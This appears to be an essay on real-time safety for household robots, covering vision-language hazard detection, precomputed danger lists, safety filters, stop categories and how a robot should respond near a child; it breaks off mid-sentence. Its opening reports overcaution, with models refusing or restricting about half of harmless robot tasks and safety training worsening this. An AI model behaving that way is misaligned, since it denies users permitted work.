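The newest models have the same tendency. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,092 tasks, each with a single image, including some that a robot could carry out without any safeguard. Claude Opus 5.5 added a restriction, asked a question or refused in 49% of these harmless tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 42%. They made the opposite error much less often, telling the robot to go ahead in 4.6% and 6.5%, respectively, of the tasks that needed some safeguard.

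Safety training can make this worse. Cui, Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on 40,000 examples, which improved their decisions overall. But in tasks that unfolded over several images, both models restricted 71.9% of the harmless ones after training, up from 10.5% and 47.4%.

Some of this caution may be a reaction to how a scene looks. *GuardianBench* (2026) is designed to detect this by pairing the same image with a safe instruction and an unsafe one, so a model that objects to every image containing a knife will get the safe cases wrong.

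### Learning from trouble instead

Ravie and colleagues propose that the robot wait until something disturbs it. A fast loop compares the robot's actual path with its planned one. When the difference exceeds a threshold, the system describes what happened in words ("the robot wanted to go straight but drifted") and asks a VLM which visible object could have caused it. The system then stores that object's appearance in a "danger library", along with an estimate of how the disturbance varies with distance. The next time the robot sees a similar object, it plans a path around it.

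In a simulated warehouse with fans, vents and open windows, a drone using this method survived 81.8% of its flights. It survived 59.1% with hazards listed in advance and 40.9% with a purely geometric planner. The paper reports 25 trials, so the gap between the first two is only five or six flights. The learning drone's paths were also shorter, at an average of 29.3 metres compared with 34.0. Arrival times were about 31 seconds for both, so the detours made less difference than the objection suggests.

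Listing hazards in advance was clumsy, but the same table shows that it kept more drones in the air than having no semantic knowledge, which is evidence against the objection.

The figure of under 5% is also a harsh measure of a list of precursors, because an entry counts as wrong if the object caused no trouble in that episode, and most precursors lead to nothing on most days. A knife near the edge is worth moving even if no child comes in that afternoon. Whether a precursor is worth acting on depends on how much effort the response takes. In these tests, every entry on the list became a region the robot had to avoid each time it passed, whereas putting a knife away takes a few seconds and only has to be done once.

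A more serious limit of the proposal to learn from experience is that something has to go wrong first. A drone that a fan pushes off course can often recover and do better next time, but it is unacceptable for a child to lose a finger so that a robot can learn. The method would also fail to detect such an injury, because it detects trouble through errors in the robot's own path or in its estimate of where it is, and a child cutting herself across the room affects neither.

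The library's examples of serious injuries therefore have to come from human experience. Records of past accidents, such as the emergency department reports on which the ASIMOV videos are based, are an obvious source. A robot's own experience is better suited to bumps, slips and sensor faults.

The robot could also shorten the list by learning from experience which warnings this household never needs. That is reasonable for the squeaky cupboard door but risky for the knife. If a knife left near the edge leads to an injury on one day in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that 100 days will pass without one. A robot that took those 100 days as proof of safety would be wrong, and people would discover the mistake only when someone was injured.

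### What skilled people look for

Drivers face a similar problem, because a busy street has far more potential hazards than anyone can watch. Since 2002, Britain has tested learner drivers on this by having them watch video clips and click when a hazard starts to develop. An earlier click within the scoring window earns more points, but clicking constantly or in a regular pattern scores zero for that clip, which rules out the strategy that many VLMs seem to follow.

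In *Some Hazards Are More Attractive than Others*, Crundall, Chapman and colleagues (2012) used a driving simulator to study two kinds of clue to a hazard. The clue can be the person who will become the hazard, such as a pedestrian walking towards the kerb, or something in the surroundings, such as a parked truck that could hide a pedestrian. Learners were slower to look at hazards in general and were especially likely to miss those hidden by the surroundings. Skilled drivers therefore seem to anticipate hazards partly by watching places where nobody is visible yet.

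In the kitchen, a toddler on tiptoe looking at the counter is a clue of the first kind, and an open door to the room where she is playing is a clue of the second. Most of the systems described here handle only objects the robot has already seen and labelled. One exception is OcclusionCBF, an earlier filter on which Kim and colleagues based theirs. It plans the robot's braking to allow for moving obstacles that might be hidden from view, but it cannot judge that a child is more likely than a chair to come through the door.

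A household robot could also shorten its list of hazards by tracking only combinations that could lead to an accident within a minute, such as a blade, a child who can reach it and no adult watching. Drivers do something similar when they watch only the parked trucks close enough to their path for someone to step out in front of the car. The robot would drop a knife block at the back of the counter from its list, and would move a knife at the edge higher up when the adult left.

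Some hazards have no precursor that a camera could detect. A glass dish can shatter because of a flaw too small to see, a healthy adult can faint while holding a hot pan, and wiring can fail inside an appliance.

Other hazards have a precursor that is nearly always present. In a home with a cat, the cat may be in the kitchen for half the day. That is a good reason never to leave a knife where the cat might land, but it doesn't help the robot predict the jump. Sometimes the robot also arrives too late to see the precursor, as when it enters the kitchen and the child's arm is already moving.

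## Can slow reasoning be done in advance and used at control speed?

If the child's arm is already moving when the robot enters the kitchen, a VLM will answer too late. But the robot could have done most of the reasoning before it came in. A large model could have worked out an hour earlier that a small child holding a blade is dangerous. The robot would then only need to check whether the current scene matches, which is a much smaller job. In several recent systems, a large model works out beforehand what would count as danger, and a small, fast test looks for it while the robot moves.

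### Buying time for a late answer

The idea grew out of AESOP, a system that Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues tested on drones and in simulated driving (*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, 2024). Its fast part looks for anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is dangerous. An object detector describes each camera image in a few words, and a language model called an embedding model turns the description into a list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The robot compares the new vector with the closest of those already stored from its ordinary, uneventful work. The alarm goes off if this match is worse than 95% of the matches found when each ordinary scene is compared with the others.

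Like HD-Guard, AESOP consults its large language model only after a small model has raised a doubt. The large model then decides whether the drone should carry on or divert to one of several places that the designers chose in advance. Unlike HD-Guard, AESOP also has a planner that keeps these options available while the large model reasons. The planner computes a path to each place and makes all the paths start with the same stretch, which lasts as long as the large model's longest expected delay. The drone flies this stretch while it waits, usually slowing down and descending, and takes one of the branches when the answer arrives.

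In 500 simulated emergencies, the drone always reached the place the language model chose. A planner that kept several paths open but ignored the delay succeeded 23% of the time, and one that waited for the answer before planning succeeded 15% of the time. The design guarantees a perfect score if the answer arrives on time, which in the simulation meant within 1.5 seconds. In timing tests with the real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds over the network and GPT-4 averaged 18.9.

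Slowing down gives a robot more time to reason only when its own movement brings the danger closer. A drone that slows down reaches a burning roof later, but a bystander robot can't delay the danger this way, so its large model has to finish reasoning before the alarm.

Unfamiliar things are also often harmless. In a test with the real drone, a keyboard on the ground set off the detector, and the language model correctly let the drone land as planned. Missing a hazard is the opposite error, and it matters more in a home, where the detector may not react because the child and the knife are both familiar.

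### Reasoning before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that does the slow reasoning in advance. While the robot does its normal job, FORTRESS prepares a list of dangers and a set of places to retreat to.

The first step is to give a large model a description of the surroundings, with an image if the model accepts one, and ask for a list of failure modes. These are short names for general kinds of trouble, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". For a four-legged ANYmal robot in a room under construction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed about ten, including sharp objects, chemical spills, entanglement and worker injury.

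An embedding model then turns each failure mode into a vector, and does the same with descriptions of scenes in which the robot has worked safely. The distance between a scene and a failure mode is

*d* = 1 − cos(angle between their vectors)

so *d* is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. For each failure mode, the system sets a threshold Δ, the largest value that a chosen share of the safe scenes still reach or exceed. A new scene counts as dangerous if *d* < Δ.

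Suppose the failure mode is "child cut by blade" and the robot has stored ten safe kitchen scenes. Their distances from it (invented for this example) are 0.31, 0.44, 0.47, 0.48, 0.50, 0.51, 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.62. If the designer wants 90% of safe scenes to pass, the threshold Δ is 0.44, because nine of the ten distances are at or above it. A new scene described as "child, knife, chopping board" has a distance of 0.36, which is below Δ, so it counts as dangerous. If a wooden spoon replaces the knife, the distance is 0.49 and the robot carries on.

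The stored scene at 0.31, perhaps a parent slicing bread beside the child, would cause a false alarm if it happened again. The designer can raise the share of safe scenes that must pass, but that lowers the threshold and misses more dangers. False alarms also add up across failure modes, because each has its own threshold. Ten failure modes that each wrongly flag 1% of safe scenes could together flag up to 10%.

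FORTRESS also chooses in advance where the robot could go. An engineer or a language model writes general strategies, such as landing on an empty flat roof. A VLM called Molmo marks suitable points in the camera image, and the system uses depth measurements to convert them into 3D positions, then stores them.

When an alarm goes off, a planner searches for a path to one of the stored places. It rejects any position too close to an obstacle or to something the threshold test classifies as dangerous, and tries another place if it finds no safe path. Ganai and colleagues assume the robot already has a separate monitor that raises the alarm. A kitchen robot would need to run the threshold test continuously and use it as the alarm.

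### Which parts are fast enough?

Ganai and colleagues timed each part on a real drone with a small onboard computer:

| Step | When it runs | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Listing failure modes | In advance | 3.7 s (Gemini 2.0 Flash) to 15.7 s (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Marking places to retreat to | In advance | 5.8 s |
| Setting thresholds | In advance | 3.9 to 5.4 s |
| Testing a scene for danger | After the alarm | 0.011 s |
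| Planning a path | After the alarm | 1.28 s |

The threshold test is fast enough for any hazard in the kitchen. The robot would respond in about 0.17 seconds, allowing 0.033 for a camera frame, 0.025 for an object detector like AESOP's and 0.1 to stop a slow arm. The child's quickest reach takes about 0.3 seconds.

The planner is too slow for the shortest hazards. It would still be working when a typical reach ended after 0.9 seconds, or when a cat landed 0.6 seconds after leaving the floor. Its planning times also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.55 seconds, so some plans probably took nearly two seconds. The test is therefore useful for these hazards only if it triggers an action that needs no planning, such as stopping or lifting the gripper. Whether that action is safe depends on what the robot is holding.

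### Accuracy on a real robot

To measure accuracy, the researchers recorded an ANYmal walking near harmless objects, such as ladders and paint cans, and near staged hazards. They also gave the same written descriptions to large models and asked them on the spot whether each scene was safe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two percentages in each row, written as a fraction. Guessing would score 0.5.

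| Method | Dangerous scenes recognised | Safe scenes recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared test, Qwen2 vectors | 82% | 98% | 0.90 |
| Prepared test, Voyage AI vectors | 59% | 87% | 0.73 |
| Prepared test, OpenAI vectors | 51% | 82% | 0.66 |
| o3-mini, asked on the spot | 95% | 80% | 0.87 |
| o4-mini, asked on the spot | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, asked on the spot | 89% | 40% | 0.64 |

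The best prepared test had the highest balanced accuracy, but it missed 18% of the dangerous scenes, while o4-mini missed none. o4-mini took about 2.7 seconds per answer, which is too slow when a child is reaching for something but fast enough when a knife has been lying near the edge for a minute, so a robot could sensibly use both methods.

Picking the best embedding model in advance would also have been hard. On written test scenes, Voyage AI's model did best for boats (0.97) and OpenAI's for cars (0.90), while Qwen2 scored only 0.72 and 0.78. A designer who relied on those results would have chosen a model that scored 0.73 or 0.66 on the robot.

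The best accuracy and the best speed also come from different set-ups. The researchers measured the 0.011 seconds on the drone, which used OpenAI's vectors. Qwen2 has seven billion parameters, and in the AESOP tests an embedding model of about that size took 0.32 seconds per description on a robot computer. That delay would bring the robot's response time to about 0.48 seconds, fast enough for a typical reach but not for the quickest. Storing the vectors of descriptions that recur would save some of this time.

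Long lists did less harm here than in the tests by Ravie and colleagues. With up to 50 failure modes, the vectors separated safe from dangerous drone scenes about as well as with short lists, or better. A failure mode such as "bird strike" has no effect on the robot's path until something nearby resembles it. The list matters, because a version without it, which only measured how close each scene was to the word "Safe", scored between 0.50 and 0.63 with the same three embedding models.

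### Training the judgement into a small network

A designer can also train a network to reproduce a large model's judgement. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for traffic rules that depend on understanding the scene: making way for an emergency vehicle, following a temporary layout at roadworks and stopping for a school bus.

During training, a VLM labels the scene in every tenth frame as risky or not, and the next nine frames get the same label. A network called a world model compresses the images from four cameras into a set of numbers and learns to predict how those numbers will change. A small classifier then learns to match the VLM's labels using only these numbers, so the car doesn't need the VLM while driving.

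To anticipate danger, the world model predicts the next 50 frames, or about five seconds. The classifier scores each predicted frame, and the system adds up the scores, giving less weight to later frames.

The trained system took 9.4 milliseconds per decision on a workstation, while GPT-5-mini took 2.9 seconds over a network. In simulated driving, the trained system classified 89.5% of frames correctly, compared with 94.1% for GPT-5-mini. The researchers also trained the system on versions of the same situations with a different look and layout, using only ten clips of each. It then scored 81.3% on these versions, compared with 84.8% for GPT-5-mini.

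On average, the system first gave a warning 2.5 seconds before annotators had marked the start of the danger. In one clip, they marked it at the end of a right turn, where a school bus had stopped. The risk score began to worsen as the car turned, and it crossed the danger threshold 3.7 seconds before the mark. The system may really have anticipated the danger, or the network may have learned that turns in these clips tend to lead to buses.

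Half an hour of uneventful simulated driving provides a partial check on false alarms. The classifier alone raised them in 8.29% of frames. Cheng and colleagues reduced this to 0.98% by using two thresholds and changing the system's output only when the score moves clearly past one of them. That is still about 18 seconds of false alarms in half an hour.

### A filter that takes written rules

The driving system needs new labels and more training for every new rule. The filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* instead accepts a rule written as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". It has two trained networks: a critic that estimates how safe a proposed movement is under the rule, and an actor that proposes a safer one. Both use an internal representation from the VLA policy π0.5 that combines the camera images, the sentence and the position of the arm.

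The critic learns to approximate a value *V* for each state *s*:

*V*(*s*) = min{*h*(*s*), max *V*(next state)}

Here *h*(*s*) is the current margin, such as the distance between the arm and the bottle minus the smallest distance allowed, and the maximum is over all the movements the robot could make next. *V* is therefore the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. If *V* is negative, no movement can prevent the failure. The filter blocks a movement before *V* becomes negative, when the critic's estimate falls below a small positive limit.

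The filter can respond in two ways. Direct switching carries out the actor's movement and takes 43 milliseconds in total, which fits within the robot's 50-millisecond control step. The other method compares many candidate movements and picks the safe one closest to the original plan. This takes about 220 milliseconds, so the simulator had to wait. The results below are for camera input, with 50 simulated scenes per task.

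| Result | No filter | Closest safe movement (220 ms) | Direct switching (43 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing a block: collisions with the forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 44% |
| Placing a block: task completed | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Wiping a table: collisions with the forbidden object | 84% | 72% | 66% |
| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6.4% | 5.3% |

Direct switching led to slightly fewer collisions, so running the filter at control speed did not reduce safety in these tasks. But the robot was still unsafe, hitting the forbidden object in 44% of trials, and the filter stopped it from doing most of the wiping.

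The filter did respond to the wording of the rule. In block-placing scenes where the controller steered the arm straight at an object, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of trials and a permitted one in 74%. With objects the filter had not been trained on, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it hardly distinguished forbidden objects from permitted ones.

The researchers also tested whether a VLM could judge failures for training. They showed 11 models single images and asked whether the robot had disturbed an object it was meant to avoid. The most accurate model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4% of the failures, so the researchers used distances from the simulator instead. The filter therefore enforces a rule quickly, but a person or another model still has to decide which rule to enforce in the kitchen.

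### Trying it in the kitchen

Reasoning done in advance works if the danger is on the list, the fast detector can see the relevant objects, and the threshold still holds in the home where the robot is working.

Any sensible list of hazards for a kitchen with a toddler would include cuts. The detector is more likely to fail, because the descriptions in FORTRESS mainly name the objects near a place. "Child, knife, counter" could describe a child reaching for the knife or one sitting with her back to it, so a test based on such descriptions can detect that a child is near a knife but not that she is reaching for it.

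A designer could get around this by having the large model name the dangerous pair in advance, in this case the child's hand and the knife. A small detector would then track both many times a second and raise an alarm if the distance between them shrank quickly. This is similar to RoboGuard's rule about the gripper and the laptop, except that neither the hand nor the knife is part of the robot. The detector would not raise the alarm if the child reached for a spoon, and it would keep working if somebody moved the knife. It would still fail if something hid the knife or the hand from the camera.

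A fast test adds little for the pan of oil, because a VLM has over a minute to respond. The test could even do worse than the VLM, because pans and oil appear in the robot's safe scenes every evening and would fall within the threshold for normal scenes. It would catch the danger only if the detector could also report haze or smoke.

Describing the cat raises the same problem, since "cat" covers both a dozing animal and one about to jump. The method Cheng and colleagues used for driving looks more promising, because a world model can learn how a scene changes over several frames and might learn what follows a crouch. It would need many clips of cats jumping onto worktops, which are much easier to film than toddlers grabbing knives. The language-conditioned filter could take the rule "avoid the cat", but it was tested on objects that stayed still unless the robot hit them. It also controls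 only the robot's arm, so it can't keep the cat off a hot ring.

### Moving to another home

A threshold that works in one kitchen may fail in another. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that developers often make a closed-world assumption, meaning they assume the data a system meets in use will resemble its training data. This assumption can fail through covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answers stay the same, as when a vision model trained on daytime images has to work at night. Moving a robot to a new home has much the same effect, because the lighting, worktops and clutter change but a toddler with a knife is just as dangerous.

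In simulated driving, Sinha and colleagues found that the detector raised false alarms in 5% of normal scenes when its stored ordinary scenes included the test routes. When they left those routes out, the rate rose to 57% for a detector that compared images directly and to 19% for one that compared written descriptions. Descriptions carry over better to new routes because they leave out most of what makes one street look different from another.

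But the descriptions are only as accurate as the object detector that produces them. In the same driving tests, accuracy was 94% with corrected descriptions and at most 70% with the detector's raw output. Part of that gap arose because the detector was trained on real images and performed worse on the simulator's artificial ones.

A change of home can also make a robot miss dangers. In the example with ten safe scenes, replacing the scene at 0.44 with one at 0.33, in which a child helps a parent chop vegetables, would lower the threshold from 0.44 to 0.33. The child with the knife, at 0.36, would then count as safe. A family that often cooks with its children could therefore make the robot less sensitive to children with knives, the danger the family most needs it to notice.

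Setting new thresholds takes only a few seconds of computing, but collecting safe scenes in a new home could take days, and somebody has to confirm that they were safe. Until then, the robot would have to rely on thresholds from other homes.

Prepared reasoning can become outdated within a single task too. In *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, a VLM uses one image taken before the arm moves to choose regions that the held object must avoid, such as the space above a laptop. In three simulated tasks with a preventable hazard, the robot finished without entering such a region in about 66% of runs, compared with 3% for ordinary obstacle avoidance. But if somebody puts a phone next to the laptop after the image is taken, the robot has no region to avoid for the phone.

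### Dangers that nobody listed

Suppose someone has tied a dog's lead to the leg of a small table with a pan of hot soup on it. If the dog chases the cat, the table will tip over. Each of these things is ordinary, but probably no list prepared for this kitchen includes the combination. Listing every combination is unrealistic, because a kitchen with 60 kinds of object has 1,770 possible pairs and 34,220 possible groups of three.

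Ganai and colleagues reply that the list doesn't need to contain combinations, because most dangerous scenes, however varied in detail, belong to "a limited number of abstract, anticipated modes". In their best example, from the construction site, the system treated a person and a ladder as safe separately but linked a person on a ladder to "Worker Injury", because the robot could knock the person off. The safe scenes used to set the thresholds included no similar accident.

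This argument works for harms, since cuts, burns, falls, poisoning, choking and a few others cover most of what can happen to a child in a kitchen. But the fast test has to recognise how a harm comes about, and there are far more ways for harm to come about than there are kinds of harm. "Person on a ladder" is easy because the phrase itself suggests a fall. "Dog, lead, table, soup" is probably not much closer to "scald" than an ordinary dinner is, since soup on a table is normal. The danger depends on the lead being tied to the table and on what a running dog would then do to the table. To recognise it, a model has to work through that chain of events, which it can't do by comparing two vectors.

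The detector also limits which combinations the system can notice. Detectors such as OWLv2, which the ANYmal used, search the image for whatever matches the phrases they are given. If no phrase mentions a lead tied to a table, the description will leave out that fact, which is the most important one.

A slow model can still catch many of these cases by updating the list. If the dog is tied up for ten minutes, a VLM that examines the room in that time could notice the knot and add a new failure mode. Listing failure modes and setting thresholds took about 8 to 21 seconds in total with the models that Ganai and colleagues timed, and newer models may be faster. Prepared lists are therefore weakest when an unusual combination forms and causes harm within a few seconds, for example when a child runs in with a balloon and its ribbon drifts across a lit burner.

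## What should the robot do when the alarm comes?

A timely alarm helps only if the robot's response reduces the danger. Most robots stop, which is right when their own movement is the hazard, as when an empty gripper is heading towards a hand. But a knife, a full cup or a burning pan remains dangerous after the arm holding it stops, and stopping can make things worse.

### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The definitions below follow *Stop Categories* by Universal Robots, which makes robot arms. The last column applies each category to a kitchen robot holding a full pan.

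| Category | What happens | With a full pan in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot loses power at once | The arm may jerk and spill the contents, and some grippers let go without power |
| 1 | The robot comes to a controlled stop, then loses power | The pan can stay level during the stop, but some grippers let go afterwards |
| 2 | The robot comes to a controlled stop and keeps power | The gripper keeps its hold, but a software fault could start the arm moving again |

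*Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules out category 2 for shutdowns in response to danger, probably because the machine could move again. Schneider Electric lists all three categories for stop functions in general and leaves the choice to a risk assessment. Cutting the power makes sense for a press or a saw, which is harmless without it.

A robot on two legs falls over without power. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the "fail-passive gap", because machine-safety standards assume that a machine with no power is safe. In their work cell, a Unitree G1 humanoid stops by standing still and balancing. The stop took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, and they put the worst-case response, including detection, at about 1.1 seconds. Braking too hard can topple the robot, and if the alarm comes in mid-step,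 the robot has to put its foot down first. Ding and colleagues tentatively compare this way of stopping to a category 1 stop, although a robot that needs power to stay upright seems closer to category 2.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes the same problem in working robots. An earlier version of Digit, the company's humanoid, would fall if it lost contact with its external safety controller. Agility later added a category 1 stop.

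Researchers have started to treat the ability to stop as something a robot can lose. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes keeping a humanoid in states from which its fallback (a preset action for abandoning the task) can still bring it to a stable stop. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) describes a system that decides, when the stop command arrives, whether the robot should try to stop or fall in a controlled way. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states. It failed from the other 6,500 or so, and such a failure would matter a great deal with a toddler at the robot's feet.

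A wheeled robot with one arm avoids most of this, but it still has to stop whatever it is carrying. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a test with a robot arm carrying water. The arm stopped in 0.73 seconds when its controller ignored the liquid, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. Allowing for the liquid reduced the tilt to 5.3 degrees and lengthened the stop to 0.87 seconds. The test covered a single trajectory, so the exact figures won't apply to other robots. But a stop of 0.87 seconds would take nearly as long as a child's typical reach, and the 0.1 seconds assumed earlier for a slow arm may be far too short if the arm is holding hot tea.

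### Freezing, letting go and pulling back

Suppose a robot is holding a knife just above a 90-centimetre worktop when a three-year-old comes near. She is roughly 95 centimetres tall, so the blade is close to her face. If the robot freezes, she can still walk into the blade or grab it. The least bad action is usually to stop moving towards her, turn the point away and lift the knife out of reach. If she already has her fingers around the blade, lifting it would cut her, so the robot should hold still and call an adult.

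To choose a response, the robot has to recognise that it is holding a blade and determine which way the edge faces, where the child's hands are and whether there is free space above. It also needs time to act, because lifting the knife 40 centimetres at half a metre per second takes 0.8 seconds. That is nearly as long as a typical reach, so the robot would have to start lifting almost as soon as the child started reaching.

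A general rule about safe postures can cause harm here. According to Robotics and Automation News (2026), China's humanoid standard requires a robot that loses its connection or meets an unfamiliar situation to default to a safe state, such as freezing or slowly lowering its arms. Both are sensible when the robot's hands are empty, but if it is holding a knife, lowering its arms could bring the blade down to the child.

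If a robot freezes while holding a pan of burning oil, the fire stays where it is, perhaps under a wooden cupboard. Carrying the pan to the sink or the garden is worse, because the oil can spill. If the pan is still on the hob, the robot should leave it there, turn off the heat and cover the pan with a lid. If the robot has already lifted the pan, the least bad action is to lower it gently onto the nearest heatproof surface away from people, then cover it.

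The robot has to know where that surface and the lid are, and whether anyone is in the way. Unlike the child's reach, a fire leaves time to ask a VLM, since the flames in tests by Hu and colleagues took 73 seconds to peak.

When the alarm comes, the robot should keep hold of anything that could fall, spill or break until something else supports it. A knife dropped from worktop height, for example, reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds and may land on a bare foot. The main exception is when the gripper has closed on a person's finger or hair, in which case the robot should open the gripper.

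Suppose instead that a child tugs at the object in the gripper. The robot should let go if the object is a tea towel, but if it is a knife, letting go would leave the child holding it. The force sensor in the wrist may give the same reading in both cases, so the right response depends on what the robot already knows about the object.

A robot that quickly pulls its arm away from a child may hit a parent behind the robot. Even if the gripper moves straight back, the elbow may swing out to the side. The least bad action is to stop, or to back away slowly with limited force, unless sensors show that the whole arm has room to move. The geometric layer can do most of this checking if the robot's sensors cover the space behind it. The load matters too, because a robot that dodges one person while carrying a hot drink can throw it over another.

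### Choosing the response before picking anything up

In all these cases, the right response depends largely on facts that a slow model can establish before the robot picks up the object. The robot should therefore choose its response then, and store it where the fast layer can trigger it without querying a VLM. FORTRESS similarly stores places to retreat to, but here the stored response also depends on what the gripper is holding.

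In the filter built by Brunke and colleagues, a language model already sets limits based on what the robot is holding, such as moving more cautiously with a knife. Those limits govern how the robot carries the knife, but the same query could also cover what to do with it if a child comes close.

The response then needs updating, because an object can become more or less dangerous during a task. A single pan might need five different responses in the course of making dinner:

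| Stage | Response if a child comes close |
|---|---|
| Empty, cold pan from the cupboard | Stop at once and keep hold |
| Pan of cold oil on the way to the hob | Brake gently and keep the pan level |
| Hot oil on the hob, gripper on the handle | Leave the pan on the hob, turn the handle inwards and switch off the heat |
| Hot oil in the air | Brake gently, then put the pan on a heatproof surface out of reach |
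| Empty pan after serving, still hot | Stop, then keep the pan out of reach |

The last stage is easy to get wrong, because an empty pan may look cold. *LEASH* (2026), which describes a safety system for robots run by AI planners, includes a written rule that the absence of a visible glow or steam does not override the knowledge that something was recently hot. Another rule allows hot tools only on supports suited to the heat.

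The robot's response also has to continue after the task ends. If the owner cancels a request for tea while the robot is carrying the cup, the robot is still holding a hot drink. Tsai and colleagues argue that the robot should secure the load before starting anything else. They use the term "safe noncompletion" for cases where a robot leaves a task unfinished but ends in a stable state without harming anyone.

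A stored response can still be wrong when the alarm comes. Lifting the knife, for example, could injure an adult leaning over the counter. Each response therefore needs a condition that the fast layer can check, such as free space above the gripper, and a fallback if the check fails. For the knife, the fallback might be to keep still and sound an alarm.

### Going back to an earlier position

A simpler idea is to move the arm back to where it was before the trouble started. *Affordance Field Intervention* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to help VLA policies that keep reaching for where an object used to be. The system intervenes when the gripper has almost stopped moving but is still far from its target. It divides the workspace into small cubes and scores each one, with lower scores near the target and higher scores near obstacles. The gripper then returns to the lowest-scoring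 position in its recent history, and the system looks for a new route from there.

In tests on a real arm, with the target moved, the VLA policy alone succeeded in 6 of 20 trials, the system without the return step in 8, and the full system in 13. The total delay was 185 milliseconds, which is fast enough for some of the hazards in the kitchen.

But the system is designed to rescue a task, and its scores do not measure danger to people. An arm moving smoothly towards a child would never trigger it. If the target is a knife beside the child, the lowest-scoring position may be the one closest to her. The scoring also leaves out obstacles right next to the gripper so that the arm can work at close range, and a child's hand could be one of them.

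Even if a designer changed the trigger and the scores, going back would still be unsafe in some situations. Somebody may have stepped into the space the arm has just left. The robot may have picked up a knife, so retracing a path that was safe with an empty gripper could swing the blade past someone's face. Moving an object back could also drag something attached to it. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher, where moving the lamp could pull the pitcher off the table. Moving the arm back also doesn't undo the robot's other actions, so a hob it has switched on stays on.

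Going back works best for an empty gripper that has just reached into a cupboard, where the way out is probably still clear.

### Digit 5

Agility's newest humanoid, Digit 5, monitors for people and responds by avoiding them, stopping or sitting down, according to a company press release of 15 September quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Agility's chief technology officer, Pras Velagapudi, told Ars Technica that the response depends on "exactly what sort of human presence is detected". *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come Close* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner.

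Sitting down is a good way to address the fail-passive gap. A robot that is already close to the floor can't fall far, so cutting its power is much less dangerous.

Digit 5 also puts some recognition into the fast layer. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, says that a humanoid coming down an aisle must first recognise that she is a human and "not a stone pillar". Agility runs its detection of people on an NVIDIA computer on board the robot, which avoids the delay of a remote server. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) describes Digit 5 as designed to work without the barriers that earlier Digits needed.

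These are the company's descriptions of its own product, and they concern factories and warehouses, where the main danger is the robot's own body. Knowing that a person is close is therefore nearly all the robot needs to know. In a kitchen, people are close all the time, and a robot that sat down whenever someone came in couldn't finish its work. It might also sit on a cat or a crawling baby, and if it were holding a knife, sitting down would bring the blade within a toddler's reach. Agility itself expects homes to need far more advanced safety technology than factories, and stronger evidence that it works.

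### Warning or acting

Digit 5 gives visible and audible signals before it moves. A household robot could warn people aloud about dangers it didn't cause, such as a child reaching for a knife that a parent left out.

A warning is the quickest response to start, because the robot doesn't have to plan a movement, but it may take longer to prevent the harm. The robot might need half a second to say "Knife!", and an adult across the room might need another second to understand and turn round, then one or two more to reach the child. That makes about three seconds, whereas a robot beside the counter could pick up the knife in one or two. Both are too slow once the child's hand is moving. A warning works better when the child is still walking over or the adult is standing next to her.

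A warning also relies on somebody else to act. If no adult is in the room, a shout can only influence the child, who might stop, or might be startled and grab the knife faster. A noise meant to keep a cat off the worktop could send it onto the hob.

The advantage of a warning is that a false alarm does less damage than a needless grab for the knife. A response is worth making if

*p* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

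Here *p* is the probability that harm is developing, *q* is the chance that the response prevents it, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the damage from a false alarm. Suppose *H* is 100 for the injury (the numbers here are invented). If a warning works half the time and *C* is 1, the warning is worth giving when *p* is above 2%. Grabbing the knife might work 80% of the time, but if *C* is 20 for a needless grab, the robot should grab it only when *p* is above 20%.

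A robot could therefore speak first and move only when it is more certain, as long as it can still move in time. But a robot that speaks when it is only 2% sure of danger will be wrong nearly every time, much like the models that raised alarms in most of the safe clips, and people will stop responding to its warnings. If the adult reacts in time to only one warning in 20, the threshold for speaking rises to 17%, almost as high as the threshold for grabbing the knife.

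## How much distance and slowness would cover the gap?

A robot can start a warning or a grab for the knife only after it has recognised the danger. A caution margin is already in place by then. It is extra distance, lower speed or lower force that the robot keeps at all times, or whenever a precursor is present, to allow for a late judgement. Factory engineers calculate the distance with a formula, which gives a much longer distance for a model that takes three seconds than for a sensor that reacts in a tenth of a second.

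### The separation formula

ISO's 2016 specification for collaborative robots defines a protective separation distance, the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before it and a person meet. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the formula as

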